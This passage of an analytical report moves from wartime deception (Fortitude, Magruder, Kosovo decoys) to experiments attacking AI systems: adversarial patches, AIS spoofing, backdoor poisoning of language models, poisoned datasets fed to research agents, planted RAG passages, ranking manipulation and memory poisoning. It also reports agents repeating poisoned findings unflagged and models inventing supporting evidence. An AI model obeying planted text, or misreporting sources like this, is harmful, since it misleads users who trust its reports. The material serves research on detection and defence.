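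That force was the First United States Army Group, supposedly stationed in south-east England under General George Patton. Some of its units were real and due to go to Normandy later, while others did not exist. Radio operators simulated the traffic of an army group, and dummy landing craft lay in the harbours and rivers. Double agents, whom Germany believed to be its own spies in Britain, reported unit badges, troop trains and gossip. The most trusted of them was Juan Pujol, code-named Garbo, who had invented a network of informants. Few German aircraft got through to photograph England, so the agents and the radio traffic mattered more than the dummy landing craft. On the night of the landing, aircraft dropped dummy parachutists away from the beaches, and Conley reports that the Germans sent reserves after them.

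Analysts at Foreign Armies West, the German army office that assessed the Western Allies, overestimated the number of Allied divisions in Britain by at least half. On that estimate, a landing in Normandy would leave a large force unused. On 6 June the office correctly noted that none of Patton's formations had yet appeared in France, and the analysts took this as evidence that a second landing was coming.

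The Germans had plenty of reason to doubt that a second landing was coming. Hitler had pointed to Normandy as a likely landing place that spring and had sent reinforcements there. The Normandy landing was enormous. Within about two days, German troops had also captured the operation orders of both American corps that had come ashore. Those orders described the landing in detail but covered only the forces taking part in it, so they could not rule out a second landing by a different army group.

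On 9 June Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion. His message reached Hitler's headquarters, and the high command stopped an armoured division on its way from Belgium to Normandy. Historians disagree about how much the message contributed to that decision, since the generals already believed Normandy was a diversion and had other reports supporting this. Most of the German army at the Pas-de-Calais stayed there for weeks.

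Normandy was a strategic surprise by the definitions in *Stratagem*. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison called it only a tactical one, because the Germans expected an invasion but did not know its exact time, beaches or strength. Their most damaging mistake was to wait for a second landing after the first had begun.

### Why contrary evidence had so little effect

The U.S. Army manual includes Magruder's principle, which holds that it is easier to maintain an opponent's belief than to change it. The principle is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War. In April 1862 Magruder defended a line in Virginia with 13,580 men against a much larger Union army under George McClellan. According to Conley, men posing as deserters claimed that at least 50,000 soldiers held the line. The Confederates painted logs black to look like cannon and kept up a show of moving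 troops, bugle calls and campfires. McClellan, who habitually overestimated the enemy, stopped and asked for reinforcements. When he advanced a month later, the Confederates had already left their trenches.

In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception, a Cognitive Process Approach*, Heuer (1981) drew on experimental psychology and concluded that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. People bend new evidence to fit their existing view, so leaks and other reports that the deceiver doesn't control usually do little damage to the deception.

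Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose an analyst thinks the Pas-de-Calais is nine times as likely as Normandy to be the site of the main landing. Three independent reports then arrive, each four times as likely if the main landing is in Normandy as if it is in the Pas-de-Calais. Taken at face value, they multiply the odds in favour of Normandy by 64, so the analyst should now consider it 88 percent likely. But if the analyst explains each report as what a diversion would look like, none of them changes the odds, and the Pas-de-Calais stays at 90 percent. Each explanation is reasonable in isolation, but it is a mistake to make the same assumption three times without counting the reports as evidence against it.

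Telling analysts to watch for deception does not correct this, and Heuer doubted that greater alertness would help. General suspicion gives analysts a reason to dismiss any report, even a true one, and they tend to use it against reports they already dislike. The German staff was alert to deception in June 1944, but Fortitude's false story was that the Normandy landings were a diversion, so officers on guard against tricks had more reason to believe it. In detection theory, such a warning lowers the threshold for judging a report deceptive, and it may do so only for evidence that contradicts the favoured view.

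Whaley likewise dismissed calls for constant alertness as useless without a method for maintaining it. He noticed that when analysts identified a dummy tank, they removed it from the map of enemy forces and gave it no further thought. They could instead have mapped the dummies to see what the enemy wanted them to believe, but he found no case in which they had. At Alamein such a map would have shown a mass of false stores in the south, which would have suggested an attack in the north.

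Magruder's principle calls for some caution, because after a successful deception one can nearly always find some earlier belief that the story had confirmed. Van Vleet mentions two reports on how to deceive, one by a planner at Allied headquarters and one by the German general Hans von Greiffenberg. Both recommend secrecy, coordination and a plausible story supported by several sources, but neither recommends exploiting what the enemy already thinks. The planners may have done this without putting it into words, or later writers may have made it sound more deliberate than it was.

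### Deceptions that failed

In September 1943 the Allies staged a mock invasion of the Pas-de-Calais, Operation Starkey, hoping to draw the German air force into battle and keep German troops in France. The Germans hardly reacted, and around that time they were moving divisions from France to Italy. They expected the Allies to invade there eventually, but the Allies did not appear to have the forces to do it that year. A deception can therefore fail even when it fits what the target already believes. Such failures are easily left out of the historical record because nothing happens afterwards.

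Another source of evidence can expose even a careful deception. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba while denying it. To disguise the destination, it named the operation after a river in the Russian far north and sent some of the troops with winter clothing. Cuban refugees had given American analysts many reports of missiles, but similar reports had been arriving since before there were any missiles, and in a formal estimate in September the analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to send them. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed the sites. Technical manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, helped the analysts identify the missiles in the pictures. The photographs convinced the analysts when the refugees' reports had not, because the Soviet Union controlled neither the aircraft nor the manuals, and because the objects in the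 pictures had no innocent explanation.

Captured documents are not always reliable, because the enemy may have meant them to be found. Before the third battle of Gaza in 1917, the British arranged for their Turkish opponents to find a bag containing false plans. Reuss (1993), in *Surprise and Deception in the Early War Years, 1940-1942*, calls the ruse a major success and notes that armies copied it several times in the Second World War.

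### The search for Scuds and the air war over Kosovo

By 1991 aircraft could detect heat and radar echoes and guide a bomb to a single vehicle. Yet in that year's Gulf War, the US-led coalition struggled to find the mobile launchers that Iraq used to fire Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The total was more than Iraq is thought to have owned. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one.

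The crews had usually hit something, but according to the survey, most of the objects were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that looked like launchers to the aircraft's sensors. UN inspectors who later examined some of Iraq's East German-made decoys reported that they could not tell them from real launchers at more than about 25 yards. Mistaking a fuel tanker for a launcher is an ordinary error rather than the result of deception, even if the tanker's owner benefits from it. No one knows how many of the false kills were decoys and how many were ordinary trucks, because few people inspected the wreckage on the ground.

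Real launchers were also hard to find. On 42 occasions aircrews saw a missile being launched, so they knew roughly where the launcher was, but they could locate a target well enough to drop a bomb only 8 times. Iraqi crews drove off within minutes. Launches did fall, from about five a day in the first ten days to little more than one a day afterwards, so the hunt may have kept the launchers in hiding without destroying them.

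The records from Kosovo are more detailed. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days, mostly from above 15,000 feet, while those forces hid their vehicles and built mock tanks from materials such as wood and plastic sheeting. NATO aircrews reported 181 hits on tanks. A NATO team then visited sites on the ground and compared the pilots' reports with cockpit video and other intelligence. In September 1999 it presented these results:

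| NATO's verdict on reported tank hits | Number |
|---|---|
| Successful hit on a tank | 93 |
| Hit on a decoy | 9 |
| Repeat hit on the same target | 19 |
| No confirming evidence | 60 |

By this count, decoys made up 5 percent of the reported hits. If every unconfirmed hit had also struck a decoy, the share would be 38 percent, but many of those bombs may have missed or hit tanks that the Yugoslav army later towed away.

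The figure of 93 is disputed. In May 2000 Newsweek reported that investigators on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks, and accused the US Air Force of suppressing their findings. The Air Force denied this. Part of the gap comes from counting different things, since a tank can survive a hit and a destroyed tank can be removed before investigators arrive. Yugoslav officers said that NATO had bombed hundreds of decoys. Both sides had reason to exaggerate their success, and no neutral observer had counted the decoys beforehand. Field trials avoid this problem because the organisers know what every object is.

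Both campaigns show how reviewers can fail to learn from their mistakes. A burning decoy looks much like a burning launcher, so the crew gets the same feedback whether its decision was right or wrong.

### From a deceived staff to a staff advised by a machine

Reuss recalls that shortly before the Second World War, US doctrine held that aerial observation and radio had ended the age of surprise and deception. Instead, radio became one of the main channels for deception, and the dummies at Alamein were built to appear in aerial photographs. A program that counted divisions from their radio traffic in 1944 would also have counted Patton's fictitious ones.

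Software might have gone on raising its estimate for Normandy while officers defending their reputations or a favourite theory about the Pas-de-Calais explained the evidence away. But the officers would still have decided what to do with that estimate. A program also has built-in assumptions, which come from its training data and settings, and an enemy may find these easier to study than a general's expectations. Van Vleet warned in 1985 that an enemy who knew the algorithms in an automated decision aid could determine its advice by arranging what its sensors recorded. The Allies knew that Fortitude was working because they could read German messages, but an army that cannot query its enemy's software has much less evidence of whether its deception is working.

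The scale is also different. German staffs spent months on a few large questions, such as where the Allies would land, while a reviewer may have minutes for each of several hundred trucks. Even a perfect version of Whaley's data would therefore be little help in estimating the detection rate for single candidates. A general who doubts a report can ask another department, but a decoy that fools one headquarters will probably fool every other headquarters that uses the same model.

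Whaley proposed mapping the enemy's dummies, and software makes this much easier. Each candidate that a reviewer rejects as a decoy already has a location and a time, so a program could plot the rejections every evening to show where the enemy wants attention. The dummy guns at Munassib are a reason to recheck old rejections before relying on them.

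## Attack experiments on image recognition, sensors and training data

The dummy tanks at Alamein had to look like tanks to a person, but an attack on software does not have to fool the human eye. For a reviewer, the important difference between attacks is what they leave visible. A truck under a printed adversarial pattern looks strange to anyone who opens the image, while a good decoy or a false radio position looks right to both person and machine. Poisoned training data makes the system mislabel a genuine picture or omit the object from its list.

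### How a pattern misleads a model

A recognition model learns whatever features distinguish the labels in its training images, even if a person would consider them irrelevant. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute describes a hypothetical model that has learned that warships are grey and container ships are black, blue or green. The model could then mistake a repainted destroyer for a container ship, though a sailor would still recognise it as a destroyer.

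The changes can be far smaller than a coat of paint. The simplest kind of model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a learned weight and adds up the results. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and the model classifies any image with a total above zero as a launcher. An image of a real launcher scores 1.5. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lightens every other pixel by the same amount. The score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, to −0.5, so the model no longer classifies the image as a launcher. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.02.

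A printed patch concentrates the attack in a small area, but an attacker can also spread small changes across an image. In a simple model that scores an image by adding up weighted pixel values, changing 400 pixels by 0.25 each could lower the score by 2. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that adversarial attacks work because small changes add up in this way. Modern networks are more complicated than a sum, but they respond to small changes similarly enough that an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

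Russia may have used car tyres as a cruder way to deceive image recognition. Satellite images from August 2023 show tyres on the wings and bodies of bombers at Engels air base, though a person can still recognise the aircraft as bombers. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, Schuyler Moore, an official at US Central Command, confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with a stored image. The Defense Post quotes her as saying that many computer-vision models would have difficulty recognising such an aircraft as a plane. These statements are not evidence of how well the tyres worked.

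### Tests on vehicles seen from above

Most published attacks have been tested only digitally, by pasting a pattern into an existing photograph. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) also tested theirs outdoors on three real cars. They placed printed patches on the roofs or on the ground around the cars, then filmed from above in sun and shade. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reproduces these outdoor results and gives the camera heights as about 40 metres for the side street and 60 for the car park. The table gives the fall in the detector's confidence that a car was present.

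| Place and position of patch | Fall on screen | Fall outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 71% | 66–80% |
| Side street, on the ground | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 25–79% |

The roof patches on the side street were no less effective outdoors than on screen, but the ground patches were considerably less effective. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors or a change of camera angle can put a ground patch in the wrong position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. A car can still be detected after its confidence score falls. If the system lists everything that scores above 0.5, a car whose score drops by a quarter, from 0.9 to about 0.68, stays on the list. Some of the effect comes from covering part of the scene with any pattern, since random patterns lowered the scores by 22 to 51 percent on screen.

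The attack failed at greater heights. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in the Californian desert, where a drone followed a Jeep, mostly from 400 feet, and recorded 22 videos. In digital tests, the larger patches had cut one model's average precision, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, from 0.45 to zero. In the drone footage, the researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, although the same printed patches did confuse the model in close-up phone pictures. Size seems to be the main reason. Shrinking a digital patch or its background to 89.5 percent cancelled the effect, and training patches to tolerate changes of size did not help. Hartnett and colleagues had a small budget and used lightly trained models, so a better-funded attacker might do better.

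Distance matters because a camera averages everything within each pixel. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports that a two-metre decal covers about 36 pixels from side to side, so finer detail blurs away before it reaches the model. In simulation, the success rate against one model fell from 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. The researchers also photographed printed decals on die-cast model cars from distances equivalent to those heights, and all 21 attempts failed. With so few attempts, the test shows only that the true success rate is probably below 13.3 percent, which is consistent with the simulation's prediction of 12.1 percent. The researchers warn against applying the figure from this test to full-size vehicles outdoors.

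The experiments also show that a demonstration can exaggerate an attack's effect. A pattern calculated for one particular image wiped out 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, but a pattern that had to work on every vehicle wiped out only 6.5 percent. An attacker in the field can't know in advance exactly which picture the drone will take, and so needs the second kind.

Attacks succeed more often in more controlled settings. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 percent for camouflage on a 1:18 scale model photographed from various angles and distances, which was lower than in simulation. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 percent, but the test used a 3D-printed car on a whiteboard, and a projector supplied the camouflage. This setup avoids weather, distance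 and most of the problems of paint.

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) assembled pictures of tanks, howitzers and other military vehicles under ordinary camouflage, including foliage, netting and special covers. Software had more trouble telling similar vehicles apart than finding them. A camouflaged vehicle therefore still reaches the list, but with a doubtful label, and the netting hides the barrel and tracks from the reviewer too.

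### Ships and pictures that were never there

To prevent collisions, large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Standard AIS messages contain no proof of who sent them, so anyone who can transmit a correctly formatted message, or insert one into a website that collects them, can make a fake ship appear in AIS data. A recommendation system monitoring a coast would treat the fake ship as a candidate with a plausible name and track.

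False satellite-navigation signals usually change the reported position of a real ship rather than create a fake one. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Those signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with imitations. A one-microsecond error in arrival time corresponds to a distance of 300 metres. The ship's AIS, working normally, then broadcasts the wrong position. In June 2017, at least 20 ships in the Black Sea appeared to be at Gelendzhik airport, well inland, though their crews could see that this was wrong.

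A false ship position on land is obvious, but detecting one at sea usually requires a second source. In June 2021, AIS ship-tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The analyst H I Sutton reported that live webcams had shown both ships still in harbour at Odesa. Bjorn Bergman, who worked with the monitoring group Global Fishing Watch, later identified false tracks for nearly 100 warships. He compared some of the tracks with satellite images, which showed open water at the ships' reported positions.

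Analysts can automate part of this check. Radar satellites record ships through cloud and at night, and software can look for AIS positions without a matching radar echo. It can also flag implausible speeds, such as 180 knots for a ship that appears to move 30 nautical miles in ten minutes. An adversary who expects these checks can give the false ship a believable speed and show it only when no satellite is overhead. Known cases are weak evidence of how often the checks succeed, because a false track that nobody photographed looks like a real one.

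*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) considers using generative AI to make fake pictures of HIMARS rocket launchers at chosen locations. These might mislead an opponent about where the launchers are and how many exist, without anyone building a decoy. The pictures would reach the opponent through social media or other outside sources, so the opponent could still use its own drones to expose them as fake.

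### How a few planted items change a model

During training, software adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Suppose a training set contains 100,000 correctly labelled photographs of launchers, and an attacker adds 50 more, each with a small blue triangle on the vehicle and the label "farm truck". Without the triangle, the 50 wrong labels would have little effect because the correct ones would outweigh them. With it, training can reduce the errors on those 50 by teaching the model that the triangle means "farm truck", and the correct photographs don't counteract this because none of them contains a blue triangle. The model still recognises ordinary launchers, so a normal accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem.

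Experiments on language models suggest that extra clean data may not dilute a poisoning attack much. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the models produced gibberish after the phrase but normal text otherwise. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text.

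Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they adapted trained models to new tasks. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and not very useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into a finished assistant, and more training on clean text weakened a similar attack. An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13 percent chance of entering a training set. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take comments on about 190,000 pages, which is a large campaign but possible for a government.

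### Why inspecting samples seldom finds the poison

The poisoned documents in the largest models' training data averaged 1,680 words or word fragments. If genuine documents had the same average length, there were about 155 million of them, and one in 620,000 documents was poisoned. An inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6 percent chance of coming across a poisoned one. To have a 50 percent chance, the inspector would have to read about 430,000, which would take more than three years of full-time work at one minute per document.

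The inspector must then recognise the document as poisoned. Gibberish would stand out, but a wrong or slanted answer in ordinary prose might not. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested automatic filters on 5,040 genuine mathematics examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones, a far higher share of poisoned data than in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Most versions of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best found fewer than half.

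Some poisoned training data may be undetectable even to a reader who knows what to look for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a language model with a hidden bias towards, say, the United Kingdom write short answers to everyday requests, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped this. One defence gave a second model a full description of the attack and had it screen every answer, and another rewrote all the answers.

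That attack needs far more than a few planted items. In most of the tests the entire dataset was poisoned, and success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not on their number. This is probably because a general preference has no trigger to set it apart, so training on clean examples counteracts it. The attack is therefore most dangerous when the adversary supplies the whole dataset. Draganov and colleagues had more success detecting it by questioning the trained model about its preferences. This sometimes revealed the attack, though less often when a password was needed to activate it.

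Tampering can be easier to find in a small training set. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* trains detectors on a collection of military vehicle pictures with only 360 training images. One person could check them all in an afternoon and would probably find a misplaced label or a blue triangle.

### Poisoned datasets and AI research agents

An adversary can also poison the data a model looks up, without altering the model itself. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (*Distributed Denial of Science*, July 2026) tested this on AI agents, programs that search for data, analyse it and write up the results without step-by-step instructions. They altered real datasets on five topics, including discrimination in hiring and the safety of driverless cars, and added descriptions that argued for the false result. They made the altered datasets available through four data-sharing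 platforms, in private copies that looked public to the agents. Three agents, based on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then researched the topics in 450 runs.

The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84 percent of the runs. In almost half of the runs, the final report contained poisoned findings without any warning. The agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs, or 6.0 percent, and in 23 of those they blamed faulty methods or reporting instead of deliberate manipulation. One agent described a poisoned dataset as pre-registered, meaning that its researchers had published their plans in advance, although nothing in the material supported this.

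Stricter instructions did not reliably help the agents notice the poisoned data. The flagging rate was 3.3 percent with a one-sentence request, 8.7 percent with more detailed directions and 6.0 percent with a request for critical analysis, and differences that small could be due to chance. The request for critical analysis did reduce the share of reports with a poisoned conclusion from 61 to 27 percent, but partly because the agents downloaded the poisoned data less often. Fewer bad conclusions therefore do not necessarily mean better detection.

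The 6.0 percent detection rate applies only to AI agents, because no human reviewers examined the datasets. A scientist who knows the field might spot an implausible trend immediately, or might never open the data because the agent's report reads well.

### Defences against an adversary who knows them

Gyevnár and colleagues then gave the agents a checklist that had them look for publications citing a dataset, signs that others had used it, statistical oddities, disagreement with related datasets and evidence of manipulation. Detection rose to 77 percent, and no run produced a poisoned report without warnings. Just telling the agents to behave like rigorous scientists raised detection to 31 percent and left 17 percent of the runs fully poisoned.

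The most useful clues were conflicts with other datasets and crude statistical flaws such as impossible values. But the adversary in this experiment had not prepared for the checklist. A prepared adversary could correct the impossible values and inflate the download counts, since some platforms count the owner's own downloads. Disagreement with independent data is harder to remove, because the adversary would have to alter the other datasets too or tell a smaller lie. A checklist that encourages suspicion could also lead agents to reject more genuine data, just as the disinformation game made students doubt true tweets.

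*TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a new filter for poisoned training data, explains why such defences tend not to last. An attacker who knows which feature a filter treats as a sign of poison can produce poison that lacks the feature but keeps its harmful effect.

For image recognition, the best-tested defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with correct labels to the training data. Aleksander Madry and colleagues tested it in 2017 on small photographs of ten kinds of object, against an attack that had full access to the model. Accuracy under attack rose from about 4 percent to 46 percent, but accuracy on untouched images fell from 95 percent to 87 percent. The defence held up partly because its designers had assumed an informed attacker from the start. However, it covered only slight changes to pixels, not attacks that use a large patch or tyres placed on an aircraft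 wing.

Checking one sensor against another can fail when both measure the same object. Yulong Cao, Ningfei Wang and colleagues showed this in 2021 with software for driverless cars that combines a camera with lidar, which measures distance by laser. They calculated a shape for a solid object that would make both sensors miss it, and succeeded in more than 90 percent of cases. They also 3D-printed the object and recorded it with real sensors. The attack worked because changing the object's shape alters both the camera image and the laser measurements. Faking an AIS position does not alter a satellite image, so an adversary who wants the two to match must put something shaped like a ship in the water.

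## Attack experiments on recommender systems and AI search rankings

Online shops and AI search assistants take much of their data from the public, so an adversary can often reach them just by opening accounts or publishing web pages.

### How invented users change a recommendation

Shops and video sites use recommender systems to suggest things to their customers. The simplest kind ranks products by their average rating, and how far false ratings can shift that average depends on how many genuine ratings the product has. Suppose ten customers have rated a kettle and the average is 3.0. If the seller opens five false accounts and gives the kettle a 5 from each, the average rises to 3.67. With 1,000 genuine ratings instead of ten, the same five accounts would raise the average only to 3.01.

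Many recommenders also compare customers with one another, a method called collaborative filtering. Suppose a shop predicts Ana's rating of the kettle by averaging the ratings of the ten customers whose past ratings are most like hers, and all ten gave it a 3. If five false accounts rate popular products much as Ana did and give the kettle a 5, they can take five of those ten places and raise her predicted rating to 4.0, even though 1,000 genuine customers have rated the kettle. Ben has different tastes, so his prediction stays at 3.0.

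The number of false ratings therefore no longer shows how much harm they do. That harm depends on which customers the false accounts resemble and which genuine customers they displace, and both can change whenever someone rates another product. Newer systems are even harder to reason about because they learn a set of numbers for every customer and product from all the data at once, so a false account can affect the ranking of products it never rated. A moderator who opened the kettle's page would see an average rating of 3.01 and have no reason to look further.

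### From fake profiles to generative recommenders

Researchers call the use of fake customers "shilling", after accomplices who pose as satisfied buyers. Bamshad Mobasher and colleagues analysed the early versions in 2007. One of these, the bandwagon attack, fills each fake profile with well-known products so that it resembles the profiles of many real customers. Later attacks used fake browsing records instead of fake ratings. In 2017 Guolei Yang and colleagues studied fake visits that make two products seem to interest the same people.

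A generative recommender gives each product a short code and predicts the next code in a customer's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) added false histories to the training data of such systems. Each history ended with a popular product followed by the obscure one that the attacker wanted to promote, so that the system would recommend the obscure product to customers who had just chosen the popular one. In one test, the attack moved a metal hose clamp from outside the system's top 50 suggestions to first place for a customer who had chosen a digital caliper.

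The experiment used two datasets of Amazon reviews and one of short-video viewing records. Fake user histories made up 0.5 or 1 percent of the training data. The table shows how much more often the promoted item appeared in the top ten recommendations, and the share of fake users that a standard detector caught.

| Dataset | Rise with 0.5% false histories | Rise with 1% false histories | False users detected |
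|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 36.7 points | 52.4 points | 0.3–1.2% |
| Office products | 21.5 points | 33.9 points | 0.0–0.5% |
| Short videos | 23.2 points | 23.0 points | 0.0–0.3% |

Most of the effect on the Amazon data came from placing the two products next to each other. When 1 percent of the histories were random lists that ended in the promoted product without the popular one before it, the rise was at most 0.1 points. With the popular product inserted, the rise was 43.3 points for industrial products and 33.5 for office products. Zhang and colleagues also chose the earlier items in each history by querying the recommender. This helped considerably when false histories were scarce, but at 1 percent it added almost nothing for office products.

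At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector did about as well as flagging accounts at random, so its d′ was close to zero. If 100 of 10,000 accounts were false, it would flag about 99 genuine accounts and one false one. However, the detector dates from 2015, and Zhang and colleagues did not test one designed for their attack. The experiment also does not show how the attack would work on a much larger site. To reach 0.5 percent at a shop with 10 million customer histories, an attacker would need about 50,000 false ones.

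All of this detection was automatic, and no moderators or shoppers took part. A shopper who has just looked at a caliper would probably find nothing odd about a recommendation for a hose clamp. A moderator who opened one of the false accounts would see up to four ordinary products. False accounts may also post written reviews, which people struggle to recognise as fake, but these histories contained no text. A list of everyone who chose the clamp would be more revealing, because so many of them chose a caliper just before it. However, the moderator would first need a reason to suspect the clamp, and the quality of other recommendations hardly fell, so it would not provide one.

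### Planted text in AI search

An AI assistant with web search finds pages related to a question and passes their text to a language model, which writes the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. An adversary can influence the answer by planting text where the search will find it, much as Gyevnár and colleagues planted altered datasets for research agents.

Dahal and Xiong (*Prevented is Not Protected*, 2026) planted passages that supported false answers to 100 questions from each of two standard question sets. The search passed the five best-matching passages to the model. The table shows how many answers contained the false claim, and how many of those a detector caught with its threshold set for a 1 percent false alarm rate.

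| Question set | Planted passages per question | Answers with the false claim | Of these, caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 60 | 59 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 96 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 64 | 36 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 92 | 1 |

The detector looks for unusual differences in how well the passages match the question. One planted passage, written for that question, stands out from four genuine ones, but five planted passages can fill every place and leave nothing genuine to compare them with. In nearly all the successful cases, a single planted passage was enough to mislead the model, so the other four mainly served to hide the attack from the detector.

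A person who reads the sources could be misled in the same way. Five passages that agree look like good evidence, so a reader who opens all five may become more confident in the false answer. Dahal and Xiong did not test this on readers.

The usual measure of an attack's success can be misleading because it counts any answer that contains the false claim, even one that rejects it. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, 60 answers contained the false claim both with and without TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages and tries to resolve contradictions. But TrustRAG reduced the number of answers that endorsed the claim from 35 to 11, as judged by another language model. The other answers were not necessarily good. On harmless questions from the same set, the judge could not decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers were correct. Instructing the model to be careful with unreliable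 evidence raised the number of endorsements from 35 to 61.

Product rankings are open to the same kind of attack. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) asked two of Anthropic's Claude models for recommendations, saved the web pages behind the answers and edited one page to promote a chosen business. A program revised the edit up to 20 times, checking the new ranking each time. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. The successful edits worked about 80 percent of the time when repeated in fresh sessions.

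Plain statements that the business ranked first, and ranked lists, generally worked better than instructions to the model. Anyone who opened the page could read such a statement, but it would look like ordinary advertising. People who read only the model's answer have even less information to judge by because, as Caville and colleagues point out, a claim from a single page with a stake in the ranking can appear as the model's own judgement. The experiment supplied the same pages every time, so it does not show whether a live search would have found the edited page or ranked it highly enough to reach the model.

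*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) reports that, in tests with fake products, models sometimes added to the deception by inventing evidence that other people liked the product. A shopper who looked for that praise on the cited page might not find it, which would be a useful warning. The models were easiest to mislead about products they knew little about, and shoppers are probably also least able to judge unfamiliar products.

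Software may have a better chance than shoppers of recognising manipulated text. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a comparison of methods for manipulating rankings, notes that researchers rarely measure how detectable the methods are. In its tests, a language model judge could tell clean text from the output of every method that meaningfully improved rankings. *SCI-Defense* (2026) points out that shoppers read the same listings as the model, so sellers have a reason to keep manipulated text fluent. Unlike shoppers, the platform can compare all the listings for a search before ranking them.

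### Research agents that follow a false trail

A deep-research agent splits a question into smaller ones, searches for each, uses the results to choose further questions, and then writes a long report. A planted document can therefore change what the agent searches for as well as what it reads.

In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added up to five planted documents to genuine search results for 25 questions. Each document supported one step of a false story and relied on the steps before it, so together they looked like several sources reaching the same conclusion. One false story was that mainstream fusion research had failed and a different method, sonofusion, was becoming dominant.

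A language model measured the effect by picking out 30 claims from each report and checking whether they matched claims in the planted documents. Claims that framed a whole topic counted twice as much as single facts. With five planted documents, 26.4 percent of the reports' weighted claims matched the false story. Reports that compared methods had the lowest share, at 14.2 percent, while forecasts of trends reached 35.1 percent.

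Most of the damage happened when the agent chose its questions. When Pan and colleagues reused the list of questions from runs with one planted document and added four more planted documents to the later searches, the share of affected claims stayed at 14.1 percent. With a list from runs with five planted documents, the share was 22.8 percent even when the later searches contained only one. Reminding the agent of the user's original question whenever it planned new searches reduced the share from 38.5 to 18.3 percent on ten of the questions. The reports also scored higher for quality.

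When agents did more rounds of research, the false story appeared less as an obvious slant and more as statements of fact. Readers would have less reason to distrust the tone, although a factual claim is easier to check than a slant. The measurements can't show how many readers would notice, because software did all the judging and the researchers chose the weights without testing them on people. The experiment ran offline, without the spam filters and site reputations that affect real searches, so Pan and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit.

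### Planted memories

Many assistants save facts about their users between conversations, such as a preferred writing style. An adversary who gets a sentence into this memory can affect later answers on other subjects. In February, Microsoft (2026) described companies trying to do this and called it AI recommendation poisoning. The companies' websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prewritten request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

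Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. This is evidence of attempts in ordinary use but not of success, since Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the sentence or whether anyone bought something as a result. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot.

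A user can catch the attempt by looking at the link before clicking, reading the request when it appears in the assistant, or checking the saved memories later. But when clicking, the user expects a summary and has little reason to be suspicious. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who asks for advice on suppliers weeks after clicking such a button. By then there is more reason to check, but the answer shows no sign of the click.

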